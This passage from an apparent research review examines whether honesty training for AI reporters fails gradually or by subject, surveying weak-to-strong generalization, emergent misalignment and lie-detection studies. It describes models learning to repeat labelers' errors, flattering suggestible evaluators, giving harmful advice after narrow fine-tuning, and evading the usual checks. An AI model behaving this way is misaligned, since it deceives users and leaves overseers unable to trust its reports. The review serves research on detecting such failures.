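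Adding features to the student lowers A but can increase e₁, so a more capable student can inherit errors that a simpler one would filter out. Burns and colleagues observed the opposite in their larger students. Both findings can hold, because Li and Cai's basic student has unlimited labels and no bias toward the truth, whereas GPT-4 had limited labels and probably did have such a bias. A model trained on human text can presumably represent much of human error, so the theory gives little reason to expect it to filter out human labelers' errors.

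The theory also implies that developers cannot always tell whether a student has more or less error than its supervisor without correct answers. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical questions, labels and trained students. In one, the student's error is 1 greater than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 smaller. Developers need some verified answers to tell which situation they are in.

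In a simulation, Li and Cai compared supervisors' accuracy with their usefulness to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when errors pointed evenly in all directions but only 0.34 when they had more structure. All their experiments use artificial data, and the proofs assume squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Language models trained in the usual way don't meet those assumptions, but the result is relevant to audits of answer keys because a labeler's error rate can be a poor guide to the errors a model will learn.

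### The questions matter as well as the labeler

Misleading background clues are a common cause of predictable errors. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may rely on the scenery and mistake a cow in a desert for a camel. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) examined whether students inherit such mistakes in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*

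They varied the share of unusual pictures, such as cows in deserts. Call this share ℓ in the data that trained the supervisor and u in the pictures it labels for the student. Their theory covers linear models. Suppose that the student has plenty of labels, represents backgrounds differently from its supervisor, and faces a test in which half the pictures are unusual. The errors are then proportional to

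supervisor: p + (0.5 − ℓ)²D

student: 1 + (u − ℓ)²D

where p reflects how many background features the supervisor mixes into its judgments, and D measures how different the usual and unusual backgrounds look.

The same supervisor can produce a student that is better or worse than itself, depending on which pictures it labels. A supervisor with ℓ = 0.4 has an error of p + 0.01D. If 40% of the student's pictures are also unusual, the background mistake disappears and the student's error is 1. If only 10% are unusual, the student's error is 1 + 0.09D, which exceeds the supervisor's when D is greater than 12.5(p − 1).

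Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in four image datasets, using pretrained vision models and training only the final layer. Students of biased supervisors outperformed those supervisors when the students' training images had the same bias. Making these images more balanced reduced the gain, which is surprising because balanced data is the usual cure for bias. A likely reason is that a biased supervisor makes most of its mistakes on unusual images, so adding more of them adds more wrong labels.

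Honesty training could face the same difficulty. Developers of the SmartVault might add many rare cases of camera tampering to the training data so that the reporter learns to recognize them. If the labelers misjudge those cases, the reporter would learn their mistakes.

Liu and colleagues improved most students by training them again on the examples about which they were most confident, with a different loss:

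loss = (1 − pᶜ) / c

p is the probability the student gives the label, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. This loss can't exceed 1/c, unlike the logarithmic loss, which limits how much a single wrong label can penalize a correct answer. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset.

### Longer training and more labels

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studied how a student can overcome its supervisor's errors and later learn them. The artificial examples contained only easy clues (40%), only hard clues (30%) or both (30%). The supervisor, a simple linear network, could use only the easy clues. It had to guess on examples with only hard clues, and its accuracy was 85.1%. The student, a small network that could learn both kinds, could learn the hard clues from the examples that contained both, which the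 supervisor mostly labeled correctly.

| Labels | What happened to the student |
|---|---|
| 75 | It matched every label but was no better than its supervisor on new examples |
| 2,000 | It finished training more accurate than its supervisor |
| 20,000 | It became nearly perfect early on, then got worse as training continued |

Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student at some early point in training gives the true answer even to training examples with wrong labels. They observed that its accuracy later declines but didn't prove that this must happen.

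Their explanation is that correct labels have little influence once the student has learned them. Under the logarithmic loss, a label's influence on the student's output is one minus the probability the student gives that label. A correct label given 99% has an influence of 0.01, while a wrong label given 1% has an influence of 0.99, as much as 99 of the correct ones. A small minority of wrong labels can therefore dominate late training.

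The evidence from real images is weaker. On altered pictures of handwritten digits, students trained on 1,000 labels beat their supervisors by 2.4 percentage points, while those trained on 2,500 labels beat them by only 0.7 points. Results varied between runs by more than a percentage point, so the decline could be partly due to chance.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that too many labels can also harm a student with no more capacity than its supervisor. Both models are linear regressions trained until they fit their data exactly. With very few labels, the student may learn too little. With as many labels as it has parameters, it reproduces the supervisor's predictions, including the supervisor's errors. It can do better than the supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels, and that range depends on the noise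 in the supervisor's training data and the structure of the inputs.

Language models may behave similarly. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues in which student language models were trained on a teacher model's outputs. As the number of examples grew, the student's advantage over its teacher eventually vanished, even when the student was much more capable. Christiano predicted the same result for developers who keep collecting faulty labels.

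### Training on easy questions, or without labels

Developers could avoid faulty labels by asking people only easy questions, as ARC proposed, or by using no labels at all. Burns and colleagues tested the first approach in chess by training models on the correct moves for easy puzzles. The models improved on most puzzles, but on the hardest ones, where people would most need help, they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse.

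In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Contrast-consistent search, a method that uses no labels, relies on the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true. It looks for a pattern in the model's activations that gives the two confident and opposite scores. But other properties behave this way too. For example, a conservative politician who would agree with a statement would probably reject its denial.

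Canavan and colleagues therefore added other properties to the data and checked which ones the methods found. In one test, a model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a math problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

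Another test used political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Nearly all the methods, when used to judge whether the claims were correct, gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions combined many readouts of the activations. The method trained on easy questions also failed. Its training labels, on simple comparisons of numbers, were correct, so labeler error can't explain its failure.

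Easy labels did help with another task. When nearly all the available examples of computer commands were safe, the readout trained on number comparisons was the best at recognizing malicious ones. On a scale where guessing would score 0.5, it scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. It scored only 0.67 with the smaller model.

Training without human labels keeps their errors out of the training data, but the model still contains what it learned about human beliefs. Canavan and colleagues list those beliefs among the properties that could be more prominent than truth, although they tested only an imaginary character's opinion and political leaning. They also studied only prompts and simple readouts of activations, so fine-tuning might do better. Combining methods helped only partly.

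They warn that such failures could go unnoticed. Developers would most want to use these methods on questions that nobody can answer, so they would have no known answers to check whether a method had found something other than the truth.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the rate of predictable human errors on questions the student is known to be able to answer. The tweet experiment varied the rate of human errors but didn't establish which questions the model could answer. Burns and colleagues varied how predictable the errors were but compared patterns at the same error rate. Both measured accuracy, which can't show whether a student has come to believe the false answers it gives.

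A better experiment would begin with questions that the student answers correctly after training on error-free labels. Researchers would then change between 0.1% and 20% of the labels to match common human misconceptions. For comparison, they would change the same number of labels at random, or to match a small model's mistakes. Repeating the training with students and datasets of different sizes would show whether a wider knowledge gap between student and supervisor, or more data, makes the student copy more errors.

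After training, the researchers would measure four things:

- whether the student repeats the misconceptions it saw in training when it meets them in new questions
- whether it repeats other common misconceptions that never appeared in training
- how well it can predict the labelers' answers, which gives q and s
- whether its activations still contain the correct answer

The second measurement matters most because a student that has learned only a few exceptions would answer truthfully about misconceptions it never saw in training, while a general predictor of human belief would repeat those too.

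The values of q and s would give a predicted break point. If students start out biased toward the truth, copying should begin at an error rate somewhat above that point, and the rate at which it begins should fall as the dataset grows. The account would be doubtful if large students predicted the labelers' mistakes accurately and still told the truth at error rates well above the break point, however many labels they trained on.

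## Would honesty training fail gradually and one domain at a time?

Honesty training could fail gradually in three ways. Each new model could be a little less honest than the last. Models could become dishonest in some domains but not others, for example in reports about medicine but not arithmetic. Or false reports could be rare at first and become more common.

Honesty training can fail gradually in one sense even if the model changes suddenly. In the invented medical example, doctors are wrong on 6% of yes-or-no questions and the model can correct half of their mistakes. If the model switched suddenly and completely from telling the truth to predicting what doctors believe, its answers would change on only about 3.4% of the questions, because doctors are usually right. On harder questions, where doctors are usually wrong and the model knows better, the same switch would make most answers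 false.

### The argument from uneven knowledge gaps

Honesty training may fail one domain at a time because models are further ahead of people in some subjects than in others. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra exposed errors in experts' solutions to physics problems, while the best models were still worse than researchers at predicting which safety proposals other researchers preferred.

In the earlier example with three invented domains, an improving model passes the break point first in specialist research and later in medicine, but never passes it in arithmetic. If training chose a reporter for each subject separately, honesty would break down in that order.

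But training adjusts one network on all the questions together. The argument therefore also assumes that a reporter can tell the truth in one subject and predict human belief in another. If it can't, only the total across subjects matters.

### What happens if one behavior covers every subject

Suppose again that the model can correct half of its labelers' errors. Predicting human belief then matches 0.6% fewer labels than telling the truth in arithmetic, and 1.4% more in medicine. If a share w of the training questions are medical and the rest are arithmetic, the predictor's overall advantage, in percentage points and before rounding, is

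advantage = 1.43w − 0.595(1 − w)

This is zero when w is about 29%. Below that share of medical questions, telling the truth fits the whole dataset better, so the accurate arithmetic labels favor honesty in medicine too. Above it, predicting human belief fits better, and a reporter with only one behavior switches in both subjects. Adding medical questions could then make a model dishonest about arithmetic, even though the arithmetic labels haven't changed. For specialist research mixed with arithmetic, the threshold is only about 6% of the data, because the predictor's advantage in specialist research is larger, at 9.1 points.

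The next table follows a model as it improves. The training questions are divided equally between arithmetic, medicine and specialist research.

| Share of labelers' errors the model can correct | Where prediction fits better, if behavior can vary by subject | Where a reporter with one behavior predicts belief |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| 8% | Research | Nowhere |
| 15% | Research | All three subjects |
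| 25% | Research and medicine | All three subjects |

The reporter that behaves the same way in every subject stays honest for longer, then fails in all subjects when the model can correct about 12% of the errors. This includes arithmetic, where a reporter that could vary by subject would have stayed honest.

A reporter that tells the truth about arithmetic and predicts doctors' beliefs about medicine would fit the labels better than one that does either everywhere, but it has to learn when to switch. Suppose the rule for switching takes 100 bits to describe, and each extra label that a reporter matches is worth 5 bits. The mixed reporter then has to match 20 extra labels to make up for the rule. That takes about 1,400 medical labels if the alternative is telling the truth everywhere, and about 3,400 arithmetic labels if it is predicting belief everywhere. Training sets are often larger than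 that, so this calculation favors the mixed reporter whenever the subject is easy to recognize. However, gradient descent has its own inductive bias and may not follow the calculation.

### Lessons that spread to other subjects

The best-known evidence that effects of training can spread across domains comes from training on harmful answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Its measured frequency depends on the questions used. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected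 questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48.

OpenAI researchers found that ordinary bad advice has a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and math. Wrong answers in every subject led to broad misbehavior. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehavior than obviously wrong ones.

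Wang and colleagues then mixed right and wrong answers from the same subject, keeping the total at 6,000. Broad misbehavior appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. Their tests found none below those shares. Both figures are far above the labeler error rates of 1% and 6% in the invented example. But they warn that 25% isn't a safe lower limit, because deliberate data poisoning can work with much less.

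Nadaf offers an explanation for why such lessons spread. An untrained copy of the model read identical answers, once with a note that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with a note that the speaker was careful. The difference in its activations was similar across four unrelated subjects, so the model seems to represent a reckless speaker in a similar way whatever the topic. When Nadaf blocked that part of the activations during harmful training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior. Dividing a fixed amount of bad data among the four subjects caused more broad misbehavior than the subjects' separate effects could explain. This is a concern for honesty training because faulty labels may be spread thinly over many subjects. However, all these measurements come from one model with 14 billion parameters.

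It may also be hard to train a model to learn a narrower lesson. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong case of a model that fit the harmful data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The harmful data still affected answers to some questions much more than others.

### Training on popular misconceptions

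An older experiment used training data that is closer to a mistaken labeler's errors than harmful advice is. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca, an early chatbot model, on false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which people often get wrong because of myths and misconceptions. When they tested the model on other, factually unrelated questions, its share of truthful answers had fallen from 39% to 10%. Training on true answers instead raised the share to 74%, and the improvement carried over to whole categories of question left out of training.

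The false answers account for only part of the loss of truthfulness, since training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions with correct answers also lowered the score, to 24%. Also, every answer in the untruthful training set was false, while most labels in honesty training are true. The test questions were ones that many people get wrong, so the experiment doesn't distinguish a model that predicts human belief from one that has simply learned to say false things. Only the first would still give the right answer where people know it.

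A companion experiment suggests that whether a lesson spreads depends on whether reliability in one area goes with reliability in others. Joshi and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each operation had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one dataset, authors who used one operation correctly tended to use the others correctly too, and the network generalized a new author's reliability to operations it had not seen that author use. In another dataset, different authors were reliable on different operations, and the network's guesses about new authors became erratic.

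Labels from people who are accurate about arithmetic but inaccurate about medicine resemble the second dataset. Their mistakes in medicine are weak evidence about their accuracy in arithmetic, so a model should be less likely to apply what it learns from those mistakes to arithmetic. If the same people were careless about everything, what the model learns should generalize further.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that training models to be more factual in one domain also made them more factual in others, although training in the same domain worked better. Training a model to report honestly about arithmetic may therefore help keep it honest about medicine, much as it does in the pooled calculation.

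### Lessons that stayed with a subject or a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested what happens when bad examples are confined to one recognizable topic. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, and it scored as well on TruthfulQA as it had before training. But it gave some misaligned answers when the questions mentioned the sea. For example, 8.7% of its replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, while its replies to a user who was bored on a road trip were harmless.

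What the model learned from the fish recipes extended to fishing trips and maritime jobs. A "domain" that fails may therefore be whatever topics the model groups together, which could differ from the subjects on a developer's list.

Another experiment trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When told to answer in the form of a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, and a model trained on only 20% insecure code did so 22.3% of the time.

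This looks very different from the OpenAI result, in which a mixture with 75% insecure code caused misbehavior on ordinary questions. The likely reason is that OpenAI's good examples answered the same sort of programming request as the bad ones, so the request gave no clue about whether the answer would be bad. In the mixture with chat, the form of the request was enough to predict this. The two teams also used different data and graders, so the comparison is only suggestive.

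Training can tie misaligned behavior to a cue even when the data includes no good examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained only on harmful medical answers, each paired with a request to put the reply between two tags. Misaligned answers fell to between 0% and 1% when the request was removed and returned to between 12.2% and 22.8% when it was present.

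A description of the person giving feedback can also be a cue. Harris and colleagues trained a small model to check simple additions, using rewards that partly favored agreeing with the user. Some copies also saw a note describing how suggestible the evaluator was. When the note described a strict evaluator, those copies wrongly approved 21.6% of the false sums, compared with 47.9% for copies trained without notes. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. In six of them the model learned to adjust to the evaluator, and in the other three it kept agreeing regardless of the note. The same data and method can therefore produce context-dependent behavior in some runs and not in others.

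Models also seem to have both general and specialized internal patterns for truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.3-70B's activations for patterns that separate true statements from false ones. Some worked across definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, while others worked in only one of these areas. Pushing the activations along a specialized pattern made the model more confident in correct answers in that area, but pushing along the general one slightly reduced its performance. If specialized patterns have more influence on what a model says, training could change its reports in one area without changing the rest.

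Honesty training on many subjects has features of both kinds of experiment. The subject of a question is an obvious cue, like fish in a recipe, and accurate labels in other subjects push the model to confine what it learns from labelers' mistakes. Within medicine, though, those mistakes are mixed with correct labels for similar questions, so what the model learns from them can spread more easily. I would be surprised if honesty failed only in medicine or across everything the model knows. It seems more likely to fail in a cluster of related subjects.

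### Answers that the model disbelieves

The newest experiments suggest that the spread depends on how strongly a model disagrees with its labels. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one of the most wrong had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

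In mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the training answers, the more it misbehaved afterward. When it wrote freely, it gave wrong answers like those in its training, but it kept some of its knowledge and still assigned the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

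A model that knows slightly more than its labelers will have mild doubts about some of their labels, while one that knows much more will be sure that those labels are wrong. If the pattern holds for human mistakes, faulty labels might do only local damage at first and affect more subjects as the knowledge gap widens. However, the experiment is an extreme case, because every training answer was wrong and answers like "the Gulf of Mexico" are more absurd than any mistake a doctor would make.

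In a follow-up with more plausible errors, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model a false outcome for each of 12 recent news events in two ways. They generated one set of training answers by telling a model to assert the false outcome, and the other by describing a world in which it had happened. They left these instructions out of the training data. The second set caused less misbehavior for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because the model came closer to believing the false outcome. Labels that convince a model may therefore do less damage in other subjects than labels it only learns to repeat, although the convinced model will sincerely believe the errors. The results cover two model families and one method of fine-tuning.

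### Broad misbehavior is not human-belief prediction

Emergent misalignment shows that training in one subject can change behavior in others, but the behavior that spreads is different from predicting what labelers believe. For example, a model that predicted labelers' beliefs would avoid recommending a bank robbery, as an emergently misaligned model might, because the labelers would reject that answer at once.

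Measurements of honesty support the same conclusion. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model trained on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, while its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Although the two scales aren't directly comparable, the drop in honesty was fairly small.

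A model's inferences about the source of its labels may matter too. In the original experiment, most of the broad misbehavior disappeared when the insecure code was presented as teaching material for a security course. Nadaf describes one explanation, that a model treats its training answers as evidence about the kind of person who would write them. Deliberately bad advice suggests someone malicious, but a doctor's honest mistake suggests someone who knows less than the model, so the model might learn to answer as such a person would. It would then be predicting human belief in every subject, and tests for malice wouldn't detect it.

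### How failure could still be sudden

Honesty training can fail in several domains at once even if their break points differ. Suppose one model can correct 3% of its labelers' errors in each subject and its successor can correct 25%. Research and medicine would both pass their break points between the two releases, so users would see honesty training fail in both together. With smaller gains between models, they would have seen it fail in one well before the other.

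Better knowledge of people could have a wider effect, because it helps a model predict labelers in every subject. In the invented example, suppose a model can correct half of its labelers' errors but foresees only 5% of the resulting disagreements, and wrongly expects a mistake on 1% of other questions. Telling the truth then fits the labels better in all three subjects. If the model learns to foresee 80% of the disagreements and cuts its false alarms to 0.1%, predicting belief fits better in all three, even if it has learned nothing new about arithmetic, medicine or research.

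Christiano and colleagues fear that methods that work only while AI can't outsmart people could break down rapidly. They say there may not be enough time to develop a replacement, and clear warnings may be hard to get until the danger is very close. Rapid progress in AI would make both problems worse. Their concern is compatible with AI surpassing human knowledge more in some domains than in others, since they expect the breakdown when AI is superhuman in "key domains". Some domains are key because they affect the rest. A model that surpasses people at protein folding can mislead them about proteins, but one that surpasses them at tampering with sensors can corrupt the evidence behind labels on almost any subject.

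"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not claim to predict when honesty training would start selecting for predicting human belief. Real networks are messier than the Bayes nets in its examples, and the paper says this could shift the point of failure a long way. In its deliberately simplified illustration, a method that fails for a tidy model with a billion parameters might work for a messy one until it has a trillion.

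### Why the usual checks would look better

Gradual failure helps developers only if they can detect it, and labelers can't detect errors they share with the reporter. The table shows what would happen in the hypothetical medical example if the model switched from telling the truth to predicting doctors' beliefs.

| | Answers that match the doctors' labels | Answers that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter | 97.0% | 97.0% |
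| Human-belief predictor | 98.4% | 93.7% |

A developer who tests the model against more labels from the same doctors will see an improvement, even though the share of false answers has doubled.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found a similar problem in a real dataset of 400,000 labeled documents. Labeling mistakes were frequent because nobody had properly defined the categories, and the same mistakes appeared in the training, validation and test sets. A model trained on these labels became confident in the wrong ones, so software that looks for errors by comparing labels with a model's predictions didn't reveal how common the mistakes were. People had to review the documents by hand to find that out.

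Averages can also hide failures. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers taught a small Qwen model a falsehood about a capital city and tested it on MMLU's 57 subjects. The model scored about half a point higher overall than a comparison model without the false training, but 16 points lower on global facts and 15 points lower on abstract algebra. MMLU measures accuracy rather than honesty, but a developer who tracks only an overall honesty score could likewise miss a collapse in one subject.

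### Signs inside the model

Some changes appear in a model's activations before they affect its behavior. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that responds to toxic characters in fiction and other text. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though their behavioral tests still showed no misalignment at that level.

That feature may not help with honest mistakes, since a model that repeats doctors' errors doesn't resemble a villain. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had trouble screening even data that did cause misbehavior. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of their false-fact datasets, compared with at least 76% in overtly harmful ones. Measuring traits such as dishonesty in the model's activations revealed that the data were false, but not which version would do more damage.

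Lie detectors that read activations can fail on types of falsehood they weren't trained on. Ying and colleagues trained some on ordinary true and false statements, then tested them on cases where a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. The detectors scored about 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. This is discouraging because agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is close to what a human-belief predictor does. A detector trained on every type of falsehood together did well, so the activations did contain the information needed. But to build such a detector, developers would need examples of the failure they are trying to detect.

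### Questions with independently known answers

A more direct test uses questions whose answers don't depend on the labelers' judgment. A later biopsy can settle a diagnosis, a computer can check a calculation, and a hidden camera can show whether the diamond is still in the vault.

Random questions of this kind are inefficient because, in the medical example, the two reporters differ in true accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably would take several hundred questions. Questions that doctors get wrong and the model can answer are far more informative. A truthful reporter gets all of them right, while the human-belief predictor gets only 20% right, so even a dozen could be enough to distinguish the two.

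Developers would also have to establish that the model knows the answers, or they could mistake ignorance for dishonesty. They could ask it before honesty training begins, or compare its written answers with its multiple-choice probabilities, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did. The questions would have to be new, because a model might have learned famous medical mistakes as exceptions and report those truthfully while repeating the doctors' other errors.

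The fish recipes show why each subject needs its own questions, since a general test would have missed the problem with that model. But the model is often furthest ahead of people in subjects where they can't check its answers, so the earliest failures may be the hardest to observe. If developers could verify a failure in medicine, it would still be useful evidence about the subjects they can't check.

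When nobody knows the answers, Christiano and colleagues suggest training several reporters with different data and methods, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that contradicts what people would believe is probably not just predicting their beliefs, so its alarm deserves attention even if all the others disagree. Developers could track these disagreements by subject. The method stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another, and it gives no warning if all the reporters have learned to predict the same people's beliefs.

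### What each hypothesis predicts

The experiments best fit the view that honesty training fails in clusters of related subjects, but none trained a reporter on realistic human mistakes in one subject and tested its honesty in others. The table lists possible results of such an experiment if labelers made predictable errors in medicine and none in arithmetic.

| Hypothesis | What fails as the model's medical knowledge grows | Effect of adding accurate arithmetic labels | Most telling sign |
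|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter behaves separately in each subject | Medicine only | None in medicine | The model repeats doctors' mistakes but no common mistakes in arithmetic |
| The reporter has one behavior for all subjects | Nothing at first, then everything | Protects medicine for longer | The model starts to repeat common arithmetic mistakes that were never in its training labels |
| The reporter treats related subjects alike | Medicine and subjects close to it, such as nutrition | Little in medicine | Mentioning a hospital changes answers to questions about other things |
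| Skill at predicting people decides the timing | Little, until the model can foresee doctors' mistakes | None in medicine | Guesses about labelers' answers improve in many subjects before honesty declines |
| Training against its beliefs makes the model misbehave generally | Behavior in unrelated subjects | May confine the misbehavior to medical contexts | The model gives harmful or absurd answers that no labeler believes |
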